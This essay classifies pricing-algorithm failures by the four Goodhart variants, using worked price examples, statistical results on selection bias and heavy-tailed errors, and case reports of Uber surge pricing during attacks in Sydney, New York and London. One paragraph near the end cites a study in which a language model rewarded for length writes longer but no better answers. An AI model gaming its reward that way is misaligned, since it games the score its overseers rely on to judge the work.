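# Classifying pricing algorithm failures by type of Goodhart effect

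## What pricing algorithms maximise and how that can go wrong

Algorithmic pricing is the use of computer programs to set prices automatically. Airlines have done this for decades, followed by hotels, ride-hailing apps, landlords, online shops and, more recently, some physical shops. The version most people have met is surge pricing, which automatically raises Uber fares when demand exceeds supply at a given place and time. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 finding that about a third of the sellers of Amazon's best-selling products were probably using a pricing algorithm. The paper also describes a company with 225 gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums that used to change its prices at most twice a year because staff had to reprint the tags. Electronic shelf labels removed that work, and the shops that adopted more of them began to change prices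 more often.

A pricing algorithm sets prices for a person or firm, the principal, whose overall goal might be lasting profit within the law. This week's sales figures can't measure that goal, so the algorithm maximises a measurable proxy, often the revenue it predicts from each price. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, studies pricing software for independent European hotels. The software's stated objective is the hotel's revenue, and the company behind it also ties its fee to the expected rise in that revenue.

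### Four steps, repeated

*Thompson Sampling for Dynamic Pricing* (Ganti, Sustik and colleagues, 2018), written at Walmart's research arm, describes the usual procedure. The program collects an item's past prices and the quantity sold at each, fits a statistical model of demand to those figures, and computes the price with the best predicted result. It applies that price for a few days, observes what happens, and starts again.

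The demand model turns on price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity sold for a one per cent change in price. An elasticity of −2 means that a price rise of one per cent cuts sales by two per cent. The Walmart system predicts sales with this formula:

predicted sales = forecast sales at the last price × (new price ÷ last price)^elasticity

For small price changes, the program replaces the demand curve with a straight line, which makes the best price easy to compute. Suppose an item sells 100 units a day at $10 and the estimated elasticity is −2. On the straight line, predicted sales at a price p are 300 − 20p, so predicted revenue is p × (300 − 20p). Predicted revenue is highest at $7.50, where sales of 150 units a day would bring in $1,125 instead of $1,000.

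Without limits, the program would cut the price by a quarter overnight. If the estimated elasticity stayed at −2, it would cut the price by another quarter in the next round, because each calculation starts from the latest price. Managers constrain the program with a minimum and maximum price, a cap on daily price changes, and a minimum margin across a basket of goods. The quantity that the program maximises doesn't include the cost of the goods, so cost can affect prices only through these limits.

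Ganti and colleagues report that many items have sold at fewer than five different prices in recent months, which leaves little data for estimating elasticity. Their system eases this problem by pooling data from similar items. A program that always picks the price that looks best today may also never try the prices that would correct its estimate. They address this with Thompson sampling, in which the program draws a plausible elasticity at random from the range the data allow and sets the price as if it were true. This leads it to experiment more with items whose elasticity is uncertain. In a five-week trial on a working retail site, the method earned more revenue than the older system under suitable conditions.

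The loop has changed little since. In *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026), a mathematical study of competing sellers, each seller fits a straight-line demand model to the latest batch of sales and moves its price part of the way towards the one that maximises revenue on that line. Sometimes the loop includes people. In the nine hotels that Garcia and colleagues followed for about 14 months, the software combined bookings with weather, public holidays, rivals' rates and other signals to recommend a price for each type of room, and the hotelier decided whether to accept it. Most of the hotels were family businesses whose managers had little time for pricing, and they followed the recommendations closely but late.

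### Revenue and profit

Revenue and profit differ when goods cost something to supply. For example, a hypothetical shop might buy lunchboxes at $4 each and know exactly how many it will sell in a week at each of four prices.

| Price | Units sold | Revenue | Cost of goods | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 120 | $960 | $480 | $480 |
| $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $400 | $600 |
| $12 | 80 | $960 | $320 | $640 |
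| $14 | 60 | $840 | $240 | $600 |

A program that maximises revenue sets the price at $10. The owner makes more profit at $12, because the higher price reduces revenue by $40 but saves $80 on lunchboxes. Revenue peaks where elasticity is −1, because a small price rise there loses as much revenue from lost sales as it gains on the remaining ones. Profit peaks at a higher price, where the margin as a share of the price equals one divided by the size of the elasticity. At $12, the elasticity is −1.5 and the $8 margin is two thirds of the price, which equals 1/1.5. If lunchboxes cost nothing, both calculations would give $10. A hotel, unlike a grocer, comes fairly close to that case, since one more guest in an otherwise empty room adds little to its costs.

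The choice of proxy also depends on who the principal is. Online marketplaces often supply pricing tools to their sellers. Spann and colleagues point out that a marketplace seldom knows its sellers' costs, and so takes a share of their revenue instead of their profit. That gives it a reason to recommend the price with the highest revenue. Suppose the marketplace keeps 10 per cent of the lunchbox revenue. It earns $100 a week at a price of $10 and $96 at $12, while the seller makes a profit of $500 at $10 and $544 at $12. A seller who follows the tool's recommendation of $10 therefore makes $44 a week less than at $12.

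Putting profit in place of revenue would repair this mismatch. It would not make the proxy identical to the goal, because this week's profit leaves out the customer who pays $12 today and shops elsewhere next month. And the table flatters the program in another way: the shop in it knows its demand for certain. Real programs work from estimates, and many of the troubles below come from what happens to an estimate once a program starts choosing prices by it. (Whether a plainly ill-chosen proxy is a Goodhart effect at all is a dispute for later.)

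### Goodhart's remark and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart made his remark about money. Around 1970 he and colleagues at the Bank of England estimated how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relation looked stable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this work as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone could control the money supply if the relation held. The Bank adopted the new approach in 1971. Over the next two years lending and the broad money supply grew far faster than the estimates implied, and the relation broke down. Goodhart largely blames the reform itself, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering much more attractive interest rates.

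Goodhart also noticed that similar relations broke down in most developed countries in those years, and that the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he summarised this in what he calls a "jocular footnote", which said that a statistical pattern that held in the past "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997.

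Goodhart's law began as a joke in a footnote, and its original wording is a loose basis for classifying failures. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation breaks the statistical relation between a proxy and the goal it stands for, and they distinguish four ways this happens. Their examples concern wind speeds, school tests and bounties on cobras, so the application to prices is new here.

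In the regressional variant, choosing the option with the highest proxy score also selects for error in the score, so the result falls short of what the score predicted. Suppose a gift shop tries ten prices for a candle, one a day, and keeps the price from the day with the highest takings. Part of that day's takings came from a coach party that will not return, so the shop will likely earn less at the same price on later days.

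The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a range where the observed link between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a baker may have lost hardly any customers while varying the price of a loaf between $3 and $3.50. If the pricing program extrapolates from this and raises the price to $6, the customers go to the supermarket instead.

In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal moved together in past data, but acting on the proxy does not move the goal as expected. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019) gives an example from hotels. Hotels raise their prices as they fill up, so high prices and full hotels go together in the records, but hoteliers should not expect to fill rooms by charging more.

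In the adversarial variant, parties with their own aims learn what the algorithm responds to and exploit it. Spann and colleagues mention airline customers who clear their browser's cookies or avoid repeating a search, presumably so that the software does not classify them as eager buyers.

Manheim and Garrabrant add that the variants often occur together and that the regressional variant is unavoidable whenever the proxy is inexact. Every pricing program described so far uses an inexact proxy.

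### What counts as a failure

From here on, a pricing failure occurs when prices work against the principal's own goal or break a legal limit that the principal accepts. The definition includes legal limits because a proxy can rise while the firm gets into serious trouble. In November 2023, the attorney general of Washington, DC, announced a lawsuit alleging that 14 of the city's largest landlords had coordinated their rents through software from the company RealPage. If the allegation is true and the landlords meant to stay within competition law, the software could have raised their income and still failed them. Smaller rules count too. New York now requires sellers to tell consumers when an algorithm has set a price (Novak, 2026, *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*). A system that omits this notice fails a seller who wants to obey the law, however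 much it earns.

Harm to customers does not by itself make a pricing algorithm's behaviour a Goodhart failure. Much of the current debate concerns surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to work out the most each customer will pay. Novak quotes George Slover of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who thinks the practice violates the idea that people should pay the same price for the same goods. Paul Singer, a lawyer who spent two decades at the Texas attorney general's office, counters that shoppers gain from loyalty discounts built on the same kind of data. Whoever is right, an algorithm that lawfully charges each customer the most they will pay, at a lasting profit, is doing what its owner wants, even if others may find the practice shabby.

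A pricing scheme can also benefit its customers greatly and still go wrong for its owner. Spann and colleagues cite an estimate that Uber's UberX service, including surge pricing, left American riders $6.8 billion better off in 2015, measured as the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay.

Customers' anger counts once it harms the principal. Kevin Bright, who formerly ran McKinsey's European pricing practice, told Spann and colleagues that the risk managers worry about most is damage to reputation. A firm that takes in more money this month but soon loses its regular customers has failed by its own standard, though the loss may take time to show in its revenue figures.

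### Kinds of evidence

Evidence of such failures comes in several kinds, and none is sufficient alone. A theoretical model proves that a failure follows from stated assumptions, but not that a real shop meets them. Case reports establish that an absurd price appeared, but because reporters look for absurd prices, the reports don't show how common they are and are often a poor guide to their cause. Company filings and court records give sums of money and sometimes the reasoning of the people in charge, who had good reason to present it favourably. Past sales data show what happened at the prices a firm chose, but, as Athey explains, working out what would have happened at a different price requires further assumptions. A randomised price experiment can show the effect of a different price, at least for the customers, prices and weeks it covered. Price records analysed with game theory, the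 mathematics of strategic behaviour, can show that drivers or rivals act as if they were exploiting an algorithm, provided the model describes their motives correctly. Simulations and trials with AI agents allow a researcher to change one condition at a time, but in an artificial market that can differ greatly from real ones. Spann and colleagues describe simulated pricing programs that consistently learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, but in a revision of January 2025 they found no evidence of significant collusion of that kind in actual markets.

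## The four variants defined and worked through with prices

Manheim and Garrabrant give each variant a small formula, in which G stands for the goal and M for the proxy. In the simplest case, the principal, whom they call the regulator, only selects, keeping the possible states of the system in which M is above some threshold. A higher threshold means harder optimisation. A shop that tries several prices and keeps the one with the best takings is selecting. Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects need an intervention, in which the principal changes part of the system instead of choosing among existing cases. Adversarial effects need at least one other party with its own aims. A pricing program is open to all four effects because it selects among estimates and then intervenes by changing a price that customers and competitors can see.

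### Regressional: the best of ten prices

The regressional formula is the shortest:

M = G + noise

The noise is random and has nothing to do with the goal.

Suppose a shop tests ten prices for one item, each for a week. The true weekly profits at these prices average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of them lie between 95 and 105. Weather, holidays and chance add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each result. Variances add, so the measured profits have a standard deviation of √(25 + 100), or about 11.2. The highest of ten normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to a table reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019). The winning price therefore appears to earn about 100 + 1.54 × 11.2 = 117.

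It really earns about 103. Only 25 of the 125 units of variance come from true differences between the prices, so on average only a fifth of any price's measured lead is real. That fraction, 25/125 = 0.2, is the shrinkage factor. It gives a corrected estimate for each price:

expected true profit = 100 + 0.2 × (measured profit − 100)

For the winner, this comes to 100 + 0.2 × 17, or 103.4.

The bias comes from choosing the highest of ten results, each from an unbiased test. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that this choice can't underestimate profit on average. The winning price's measured profit is at least as high as that of the truly best price, or it wouldn't have won, while its true profit is at most as high. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as that of the truly best price, which averages zero. Economists call the general tendency the winner's curse, after auctions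 in which the bidder who most overvalues an item tends to win it.

The shop should still pick the price with the highest estimate. Shrinkage pulls all ten estimates towards 100 in the same proportion, so their order doesn't change, and 103 is better than the 100 that a price picked at random would earn. (With perfect knowledge, the shop would earn about 108.) But 117 is too high a forecast to use when ordering stock or hiring staff.

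Correcting the estimates changes which price the shop picks only when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the shop tests another price for sixteen weeks instead of one, which cuts the noise from 10 to 2.5 and raises the shrinkage factor to 25/31.25 = 0.8. If that price measures 108, its corrected estimate is 106.4, which is higher than the corrected estimate for the price that measured 117 in a single week.

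The average disappointment also shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of noise apart. The average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 when all three are equally good. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so it greatly overstated how quickly the disappointment shrinks.

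For the regressional variant, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) proposes using the corrected estimate, which statisticians call a Bayes estimate. Calculating it requires some idea of how much true values vary. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta estimate that spread from past experiments and apply the correction to new ones. A shop with no such record can test the winning price again. The error in the second test played no part in the selection, so the result is an unbiased forecast.

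Fresh data are a weaker safeguard when a program sets a separate price or discount for each customer. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the common practice of fitting one model to choose the decisions and another, on separate data, to predict how well they will do. Where there are few data on unusual customers, both models may smooth their estimates in the same way and so overrate the same offers. In a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, where no assignment could beat a random one, the model-based method still reported employment gains of around 60 per cent. Splitting the data works when a seller tests a few options on everyone, as with the ten prices, because the average result of each option is then an unbiased estimate.

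Bastani and colleagues call all of this the winner's curse. But an error that stays small on past decisions and grows once the program makes different ones looks closer to the extremal variant as Manheim and Garrabrant define it.

### Extremal: a demand curve seen only near 40

There are two ways for a proxy to fail at extreme values. In model insufficiency, one relation holds everywhere, but the principal has learned a simplified version of it from a narrow range:

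M = G(s) + G′(s)

Here s is the state of the system, and G′(s) is the error due to the simplification. This error is small where the principal collected the data and large elsewhere.

Suppose true demand for a product is 100 minus the price, and the seller has only ever charged about 40. At 40 it sells 60 units. A price rise of one unit, or 2.5 per cent, loses one sale in 60, or about 1.7 per cent, which gives an elasticity of −0.67. The seller's program assumes that elasticity is the same at every price:

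predicted sales = 60 × (price ÷ 40)^−0.67

At prices between 38 and 42, predicted revenue is never off by more than 4 in about 2,400, so there is no reason in the data to doubt the formula. But because the formula fixes elasticity at −0.67, raising the price always gains more from each unit sold than it loses in sales, and predicted revenue keeps rising with price, without limit.

| Price | Predicted sales | Predicted revenue | True sales | True revenue |
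|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 60 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 52 | 2,585 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 38 | 3,024 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 33 | 3,257 | 0 | 0 |

True revenue peaks at a price of 50 and falls to zero at 100. A modest price increase would have helped, but following the same formula too far does harm.

Ordinary limits on price changes help a lot here. If the program can raise the price by at most 10 per cent a round and estimates elasticity afresh from each round's sales, it moves from 40 to 44, 48.4 and 53.2. At 53.2 the true elasticity is about −1.14, so the program starts to lower the price back towards 50. Revenue at 53.2 is still within half a per cent of the maximum. The wrong formula does little damage because the program uses it only near its latest data.

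A change of regime is harder to catch. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as a relation that switches at some value a of the proxy:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a
G = M + y, where M > a

Suppose the seller has learned the correct straight line, 100 minus the price, but a competitor sells the same product at 45. The line holds up to a price of 45, above which all but ten customers leave. The program computes the best price as 50 and predicts revenue of 2,500, but true revenue at that price is 500. In the formula, a is 2,475, the revenue at a price of 45; x is zero; and y at the price of 50 is −2,000. More sales data from prices below 45 would not correct the error, because they would fit the line.

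Even when a seller has chosen the right family of demand curves, estimation errors in one direction can cost more than errors in the other. *Post-estimation Adjustments in Data-driven Decision-making with Applications in Pricing* (Albert, Biggs and Chen, 2025) studies this asymmetry and derives a correction to apply after the program has computed a price. If demand for the lunchboxes, which cost the seller $4 each, has a constant elasticity of −2, the most profitable price is $8. A seller who estimates −2.5 charges $6.67 and loses 4 per cent of the attainable profit. An equal error in the other direction, to −1.5, leads to a price of $12 and a loss of 11 per cent. In the paper's numerical experiments, the correction raised revenue most where data were scarce, as with new products or prices that had rarely changed.

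Demski and Garrabrant compare the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. For the extremal variant, they suggest optimising less hard, for instance by quantilisation, which picks at random among the better options in a set the principal already trusts. A Bayes estimate could also help in principle, but only if the principal's prior beliefs allow for possibilities outside the data, such as the competitor at 45.

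Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the move into unfamiliar conditions to optimisation. A storm or a strike can also push a market into such conditions while the program keeps pricing by the old relationship, and it seems reasonable to extend the label to these cases.

### Causal: full hotels and departing subscribers

Causal effects differ from these because the relation in the data can be perfectly accurate and still be useless for deciding what to do. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three interventions by which part of the system the principal changes.

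A shared-cause intervention acts on something that drives both the proxy and the goal. For example, a firm's first-month revenue and its lasting revenue may be correlated across towns because both depend on how many people have heard of the firm. If the firm advertises until everyone in every town has heard of it, both may rise. The remaining differences in first-month revenue then have other causes and predict little about lasting revenue, so the firm should stop using them to choose where to expand.

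An intermediary intervention changes a variable through which the goal affects the proxy. Suppose satisfied guests write good reviews, and a hotel's software charges more for well-reviewed rooms. The room rate then indicates how satisfied guests are. If the hotel buys reviews, the rate rises but the guests are no happier.

Metric manipulation means setting the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes the grades in Manheim and Garrabrant's example. In their formal version, nothing else changes, so the manipulation makes the proxy useless but doesn't harm the goal. Prices are different because customers respond to them. The two cases below come closest to metric manipulation, but in both, changing the proxy also harms the goal.

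In a numerical version of Athey's hotel example, suppose a hotel charges 100 on quiet nights and sells 50 rooms, and charges 150 on busy nights and sells 90. A program that fits a line to these records finds that a price 50 higher goes with 40 more rooms sold. It raises the price to 150 on quiet nights too, and predicts revenue of 13,500 a night. Only 25 rooms sell, and revenue on a quiet night falls from 5,000 to 3,750. The proxy, predicted revenue, was badly wrong because the program's model treated high prices as a cause of high demand, when they were a response to it.

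Testing the model on held-out data, the standard check on a predictive model, would not have caught this, because the held-out nights show the same pattern as the others. Athey points out that a model with the true effect of price would fit those nights worse. She also says the naive model is the right one for a hotel chain that wants to estimate how full its competitors are from their posted prices, because the chain is only predicting occupancy, not changing prices.

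This problem is called price confounding. Past prices responded to demand, so they are a misleading guide to what a price change would do. In principle, the seller can solve this by varying prices at random, so that high prices fall on quiet and busy nights alike. Without such an experiment, an analyst has to find price changes that did not follow demand. Garcia and colleagues found some where busy hoteliers adopted the software's recommendations late. They compared sales in the gap between a recommendation and its adoption with sales just afterwards, when the price had changed but demand was much the same. Bookings were too sparse for this comparison to be precise at individual hotels, so they combined it with a statistical method that controls for many other influences. The combined method produced plausible negative elasticities where the usual methods did not.

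In the other case, the loss appears over time. Suppose a subscription costs 10 a month and 90 per cent of subscribers stay from each month to the next. The average subscriber then stays for 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 months and pays 100 in total. The firm raises the price for new subscribers to 12. The same number of people sign up, so first-month revenue rises by 20 per cent, but monthly retention drops to 85 per cent. The average stay falls to 1/0.15 = 6.7 months and total revenue per subscriber falls to 80, a loss of 20 per cent.

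| | Price of 10 | Price of 12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per new subscriber, first month | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| Revenue per new subscriber, first three months | 27.10 | 30.87 | +14% |
| Revenue per new subscriber, whole stay | 100 | 80 | −20% |

In the past, first-month revenue may have been a good guide to lasting revenue, because both rose when the service improved. The price rise increased first-month revenue without improving the service. A randomised experiment might not expose this, because the higher price would still be 14 per cent ahead after three months, and its cumulative revenue would fall behind only in the tenth. Randomisation ensures that the measured effect on the proxy is real, but the seller still has to measure retention, or wait. At a price of 12, the seller needs monthly retention of at least 88 per cent to break even, which it could check within a few months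 if it had enough subscribers.

Demski and Garrabrant's answer to the causal variant is to get the counterfactuals right, which means working out what would happen under each action. They acknowledge that this is itself an unsolved problem. In pricing, though, an experiment can often show what would happen at different prices.

### Adversarial: someone else moves the proxy

The adversarial variant needs two sets of goals and metrics, with R for the principal (the regulator) and A for the other party (the agent):

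M_R = G_R + X
M_A = G_A × X

X is the part of the principal's proxy that does not reflect the goal. For example, if a hotel's software counts every online search as demand, a competitor can search for rooms it does not want and drive the hotel's price above what real guests will pay.

Because the agent's formula multiplies by X, the principal's selection can end up helping the agent. If X averages zero, the agent's score is unrelated to the agent's goal over all possible states, because X is negative as often as it is positive. Once the principal selects for a high M_R, X is mostly positive in the remaining states, so a high agent's score is associated with what the agent wants. The agent only has to choose its score after seeing the principal's.

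Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial misalignment and relate it to Campbell's law, Donald Campbell's warning that indicators are prone to corruption when people use them to make decisions. Here the agent has its own goal from the start. In a cobra effect, the principal causes the problem by rewarding the agent according to the proxy, which adds M_R to the agent's existing goals. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

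A hotel that pays its manager a bonus based on the average rate per room sold could suffer either of two kinds of cobra effect. In a normal cobra effect, the agent acts on a cause that the principal overlooked. The manager might get a friendly supplier to book a few rooms at absurdly high rates and refund the difference through another account. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects which cases are measured. The manager might turn away cheap bookings and leave the rooms empty. Ride-hailing drivers who log off together to trigger surge pricing, analysed later, resemble the normal kind.

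Other parties can also cause any of the other three variants by adding noise, pushing a program outside its familiar range or acting on the causes behind its data. The adversarial variant differs in who causes the failure and why. Defences against it are weak. A seller can keep secret what its program responds to, which helps only until others work it out from the prices. It can also choose a rule so simple that outsiders have little influence on the inputs, but such a rule ignores useful information.

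Testing is of limited use because, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, adversaries have reason to hold back until the tests are over. Demski and Garrabrant also expect the variants to appear in roughly this order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial.

### When rare errors are very large

The advice to pick the winner even though its score is inflated assumes that the errors have a thin tail. The normally distributed noise in the ten-price example does, so very large errors are rare enough that a search will almost never include one. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they are rare but still occur. Under a power law, for example, doubling the size of a large error always divides its frequency by the same factor.

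*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens to the goal as selection on M = G + error becomes stricter, assuming the error is independent of the goal.

If the errors and the goal are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers fades extremely slowly as optimisation gets harder, and the goal keeps improving. If the errors are exponential, which gives them a somewhat thicker tail, and the goal has a fixed maximum, the goal improves up to a point and then stays level. If the errors follow a power law and the goal has the same limit, the goal first rises and then falls back to the level of an option picked at random.

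The difference arises because error has to make up the rest of a very high score. Suppose a program looks for a score of 1,000 and true values lie between 0 and 1. A good option needs an error of 999 and a bad one needs 1,000. Under a power law these errors are almost equally likely, so the score hardly distinguishes the two options. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, an error of 1,000 is thousands of times rarer than one of 999, so a high score is still good evidence that an option is good.

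The tail of the goal also matters, because the proxy may stay reliable if good options can be as extreme as bad measurements. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal and the measurement error both follow power laws, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top if the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes negatively correlated with the goal among the top scorers if the error does.

The same thing can happen in a price search. Suppose the shop's true profits are again 100 give or take 5, with noise of 10, but one test record in a thousand is corrupt and contains a random number above 1,000. These records have the same effect as a power law, although they don't follow one.

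| Prices tested | Winner's true profit, all records sound | Chance of at least one corrupt record | Winner's true profit, with corrupt records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 103.4 | 1% | 103.4 |
| 100 | 105.6 | 10% | 105.1 |
| 1,000 | 107.2 | 63% | 102.7 |
| 10,000 | 108.6 | almost 100% | 100.0 |

A wider search always helps when the records are sound, but when a few are corrupt, it helps only at first, and then the gains shrink until the shop does no better than choosing at random. Although nobody would try 10,000 prices for a candle, a program that searches over price, discount, day and customer group can quickly reach that many combinations.

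Uniform shrinkage doesn't solve this. A factor of 0.2 turns a corrupt reading of 1,000 into 280, which still wins easily. The method of Mudd and colleagues would do worse, because it is designed to leave extreme results almost unshrunk, and the same reading would remain above 999. Their choice makes sense if the noise is well behaved and a few experiments really do have enormous effects. But for most established products, a mistake in the data is more likely than a price that multiplies profit by ten. Retesting the winner for one more week would expose nearly every corrupt record.

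So far the worst outcome has been an average price. The outcome can be worse than average if large errors occur mainly at prices that serve the goal poorly, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm then has no limit in theory. An obvious source of this pattern in pricing is that managers avoid prices they expect to do badly, so bad prices tend to have the least data and the least reliable estimates.

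Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look more closely at errors that depend on the goal. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the dependence changes little, and the goal still rises without limit as selection becomes stricter. They call this outcome benign. They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which options with a low true value are the ones prone to large errors, so selection drives the goal down to its minimum. In that example a lighter tail makes things worse, because only the poorest options can then produce a given large error. A seller would therefore need to know which options have large errors as well as how common those errors are.

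Data on either point are scarce. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback, in which an algorithm changes the behaviour it measures, may produce heavy tails. They simulated a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever they are shown, and used a proxy that underestimated this tendency. The proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across candidate settings, but the setting with the best proxy score reached only 986 on the goal, while the best available setting reached 56,539. They do not claim the simulation proves that real systems behave this way. Prices also affect later demand, as the departing subscribers show, but each shop would have to check its own records to find out whether its profit estimates have heavy-tailed errors.

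El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a cautious rule of thumb for when the tails may be heavy. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, the principal should select at least the top 49 per cent of options. Safely selecting only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

### Telling the variants apart

The most useful test is whether the problem would vanish if the principal only looked for cases with a high proxy instead of causing them. A coach company that only needs to know which hotels are full can safely rely on high prices, so the hotel's mistake is causal. The ten-price shop would still have its problem if it only looked, because the inflated figure of 117 is already in its records before it changes anything.

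Results alone may not distinguish the causal variant from the regressional one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, applies the same four labels and treats the causal variant as a generalisation of the regressional one. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, a model rewarded for length will write longer answers that are no better. In those experiments, the outcome would look much like selection for noise, so telling the two apart requires knowing how the data arose.

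Asking what more data of the same kind would do also helps classify a failure. A regressional error shrinks with more data. If the shop tests each of its ten prices for sixteen weeks, the winner appears to earn 108.6 and really earns about 106.9, so the gap falls from 14 to less than 2. More nights of the hotel's old records would only make the wrong estimate more precise. More sales at prices near 40 might eventually show that the demand curve bends differently from the program's formula, but they would never reveal the competitor at 45.

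In an extremal failure, the prediction should be accurate within the range of past prices and inaccurate outside it, so the analyst can check whether the problem stops when the price returns to that range. This test doesn't always identify a single type of failure. For example, a subscription price of 12 may be higher than any the firm has charged before and also reduce retention, in which case both the extremal and causal labels fit.

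A failure is adversarial if it occurred only because someone else knew how the program responds and had something to gain from it. Price data alone may not show whether this was the case. Suppose a bakery's software raises the price of a loaf to $6 and customers go to a supermarket that charges $3. If the supermarket has always charged $3, the failure is extremal. If it cut its price to $3 because it had noticed that the bakery's software raises prices whenever a competitor cuts them, the failure is adversarial. The bakery's sales figures could look the same in both cases.

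## Case reports of extreme prices in emergencies and runaway repricing

An emergency can take a market out of familiar conditions within minutes, so emergencies are a natural place to look for the extremal variant. The journalists and lawyers who recorded the cases below did not use Manheim and Garrabrant's labels, so sorting the cases into variants requires interpretation.

### Surge pricing during attacks

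On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and many people left the surrounding offices and shops. Uber's fares in the area rose to about four times the normal rate. *This is how Uber's 'surge pricing' works* (Kedmey, 2014) reports that one rider complained of a A$100 minimum fare. Uber later said it was "truly sorry".

Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) explains surge pricing with the example of thousands of people leaving a concert, and the 2014 version presumably worked on the same principle. A crowd leaving a concert and a crowd fleeing a gunman both appear in the data as a sudden rise in requests. After a concert, a higher fare brings in revenue and probably does little harm to Uber's reputation, but during the siege it led to accusations that the company was profiting from a potentially deadly emergency. The program had correctly detected a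 shortage of cars, but a high fare no longer served Uber's interests.

Similar episodes followed in New York and London. After a bomb injured dozens of people in Manhattan's Chelsea district on 17 September 2016, Uber's fares nearly doubled. The company told Roberts, for *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing* (2016), that it removed the increase almost immediately after learning of the explosion. It appeared to be refunding the extra charges. Roberts notes that Uber announced the suspension well before the complaints he quotes, so those riders may have been mistaken or posted long after their trips.

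On 3 June 2017, three men attacked people around London Bridge with a van and knives. One rider reported a fare of 2.1 times the normal rate. Uber's London manager said the company suspended surge pricing at about 10.50 p.m., nearly an hour after the attack began (John, 2017, *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack*). The suspension first covered the area of the attack and then all of central London. Uber also made rides from the affected area free.

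The extremal label fits these cases if "extreme" describes the situation and not only the price. A proxy that leaves out public anger may do little harm on ordinary nights, when few riders are angry, but the omission matters a great deal during an attack. The label also has to cover conditions that came from an outside event rather than from optimisation. The refunds and the apology suggest that Uber thought these fares worked against its interests. The reports don't include how many customers it lost, if any.

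### The New York cap

Uber had already agreed to limit emergency fares in New York before the Sydney siege. Its fares had risen steeply after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and in April 2014 the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, wrote that the company might have broken the law on price gouging (charging excessive prices for essentials in an emergency). Uber accepted the three-year agreement in July 2014, as Vaughan describes in *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*.

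Uber's agreement with the New York attorney general applies during an "abnormal disruption of the market", such as extreme weather, a power shortage, a strike or a war that leads to a state of emergency. Fares must then stay within the range of the previous 60 days. According to City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general*, this range excludes the three highest prices charged on different days.

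Suppose the highest fares on the five busiest days were 4.2, 3.9, 3.5, 2.8 and 2.7 times the normal fare. The formula excludes the three highest, so the ceiling is 2.8. That was the actual ceiling in New York during the blizzard of January 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard*. If Uber followed the formula, its fares had reached that level on at least four days in the previous two months.

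The cap keeps prices, though not necessarily other conditions, within the range the algorithm has seen. It works like the limit on price changes in the earlier demand-curve example. Excluding the three highest prices keeps a few unusual nights, perhaps earlier emergencies, from raising the cap.

But a price within the usual range can still do harm in an unusual situation. A ceiling of 2.8 would have blocked the Sydney fares but allowed those reported in New York in 2016 and in London. The agreement was still in force when the Chelsea bomb went off, and riders complained anyway. A cap that depends on a state of emergency also can't limit the fares charged before officials declare one. Even the capped fares had critics. On the day of the blizzard, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, said it would be immoral to charge people extra because of a natural disaster.

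Other rules use a much tighter benchmark. In 2023, New York Attorney General Letitia James proposed comparing a dynamic price with the median price at the same time one week before the disruption. An increase of more than 10 per cent could count as gouging unless the firm could justify it with records of its costs (*Attorney General James Announces Price Gouging Rules to Protect Consumers*, 2023). California law also uses 10 per cent, but measures the increase from the price just before the emergency.

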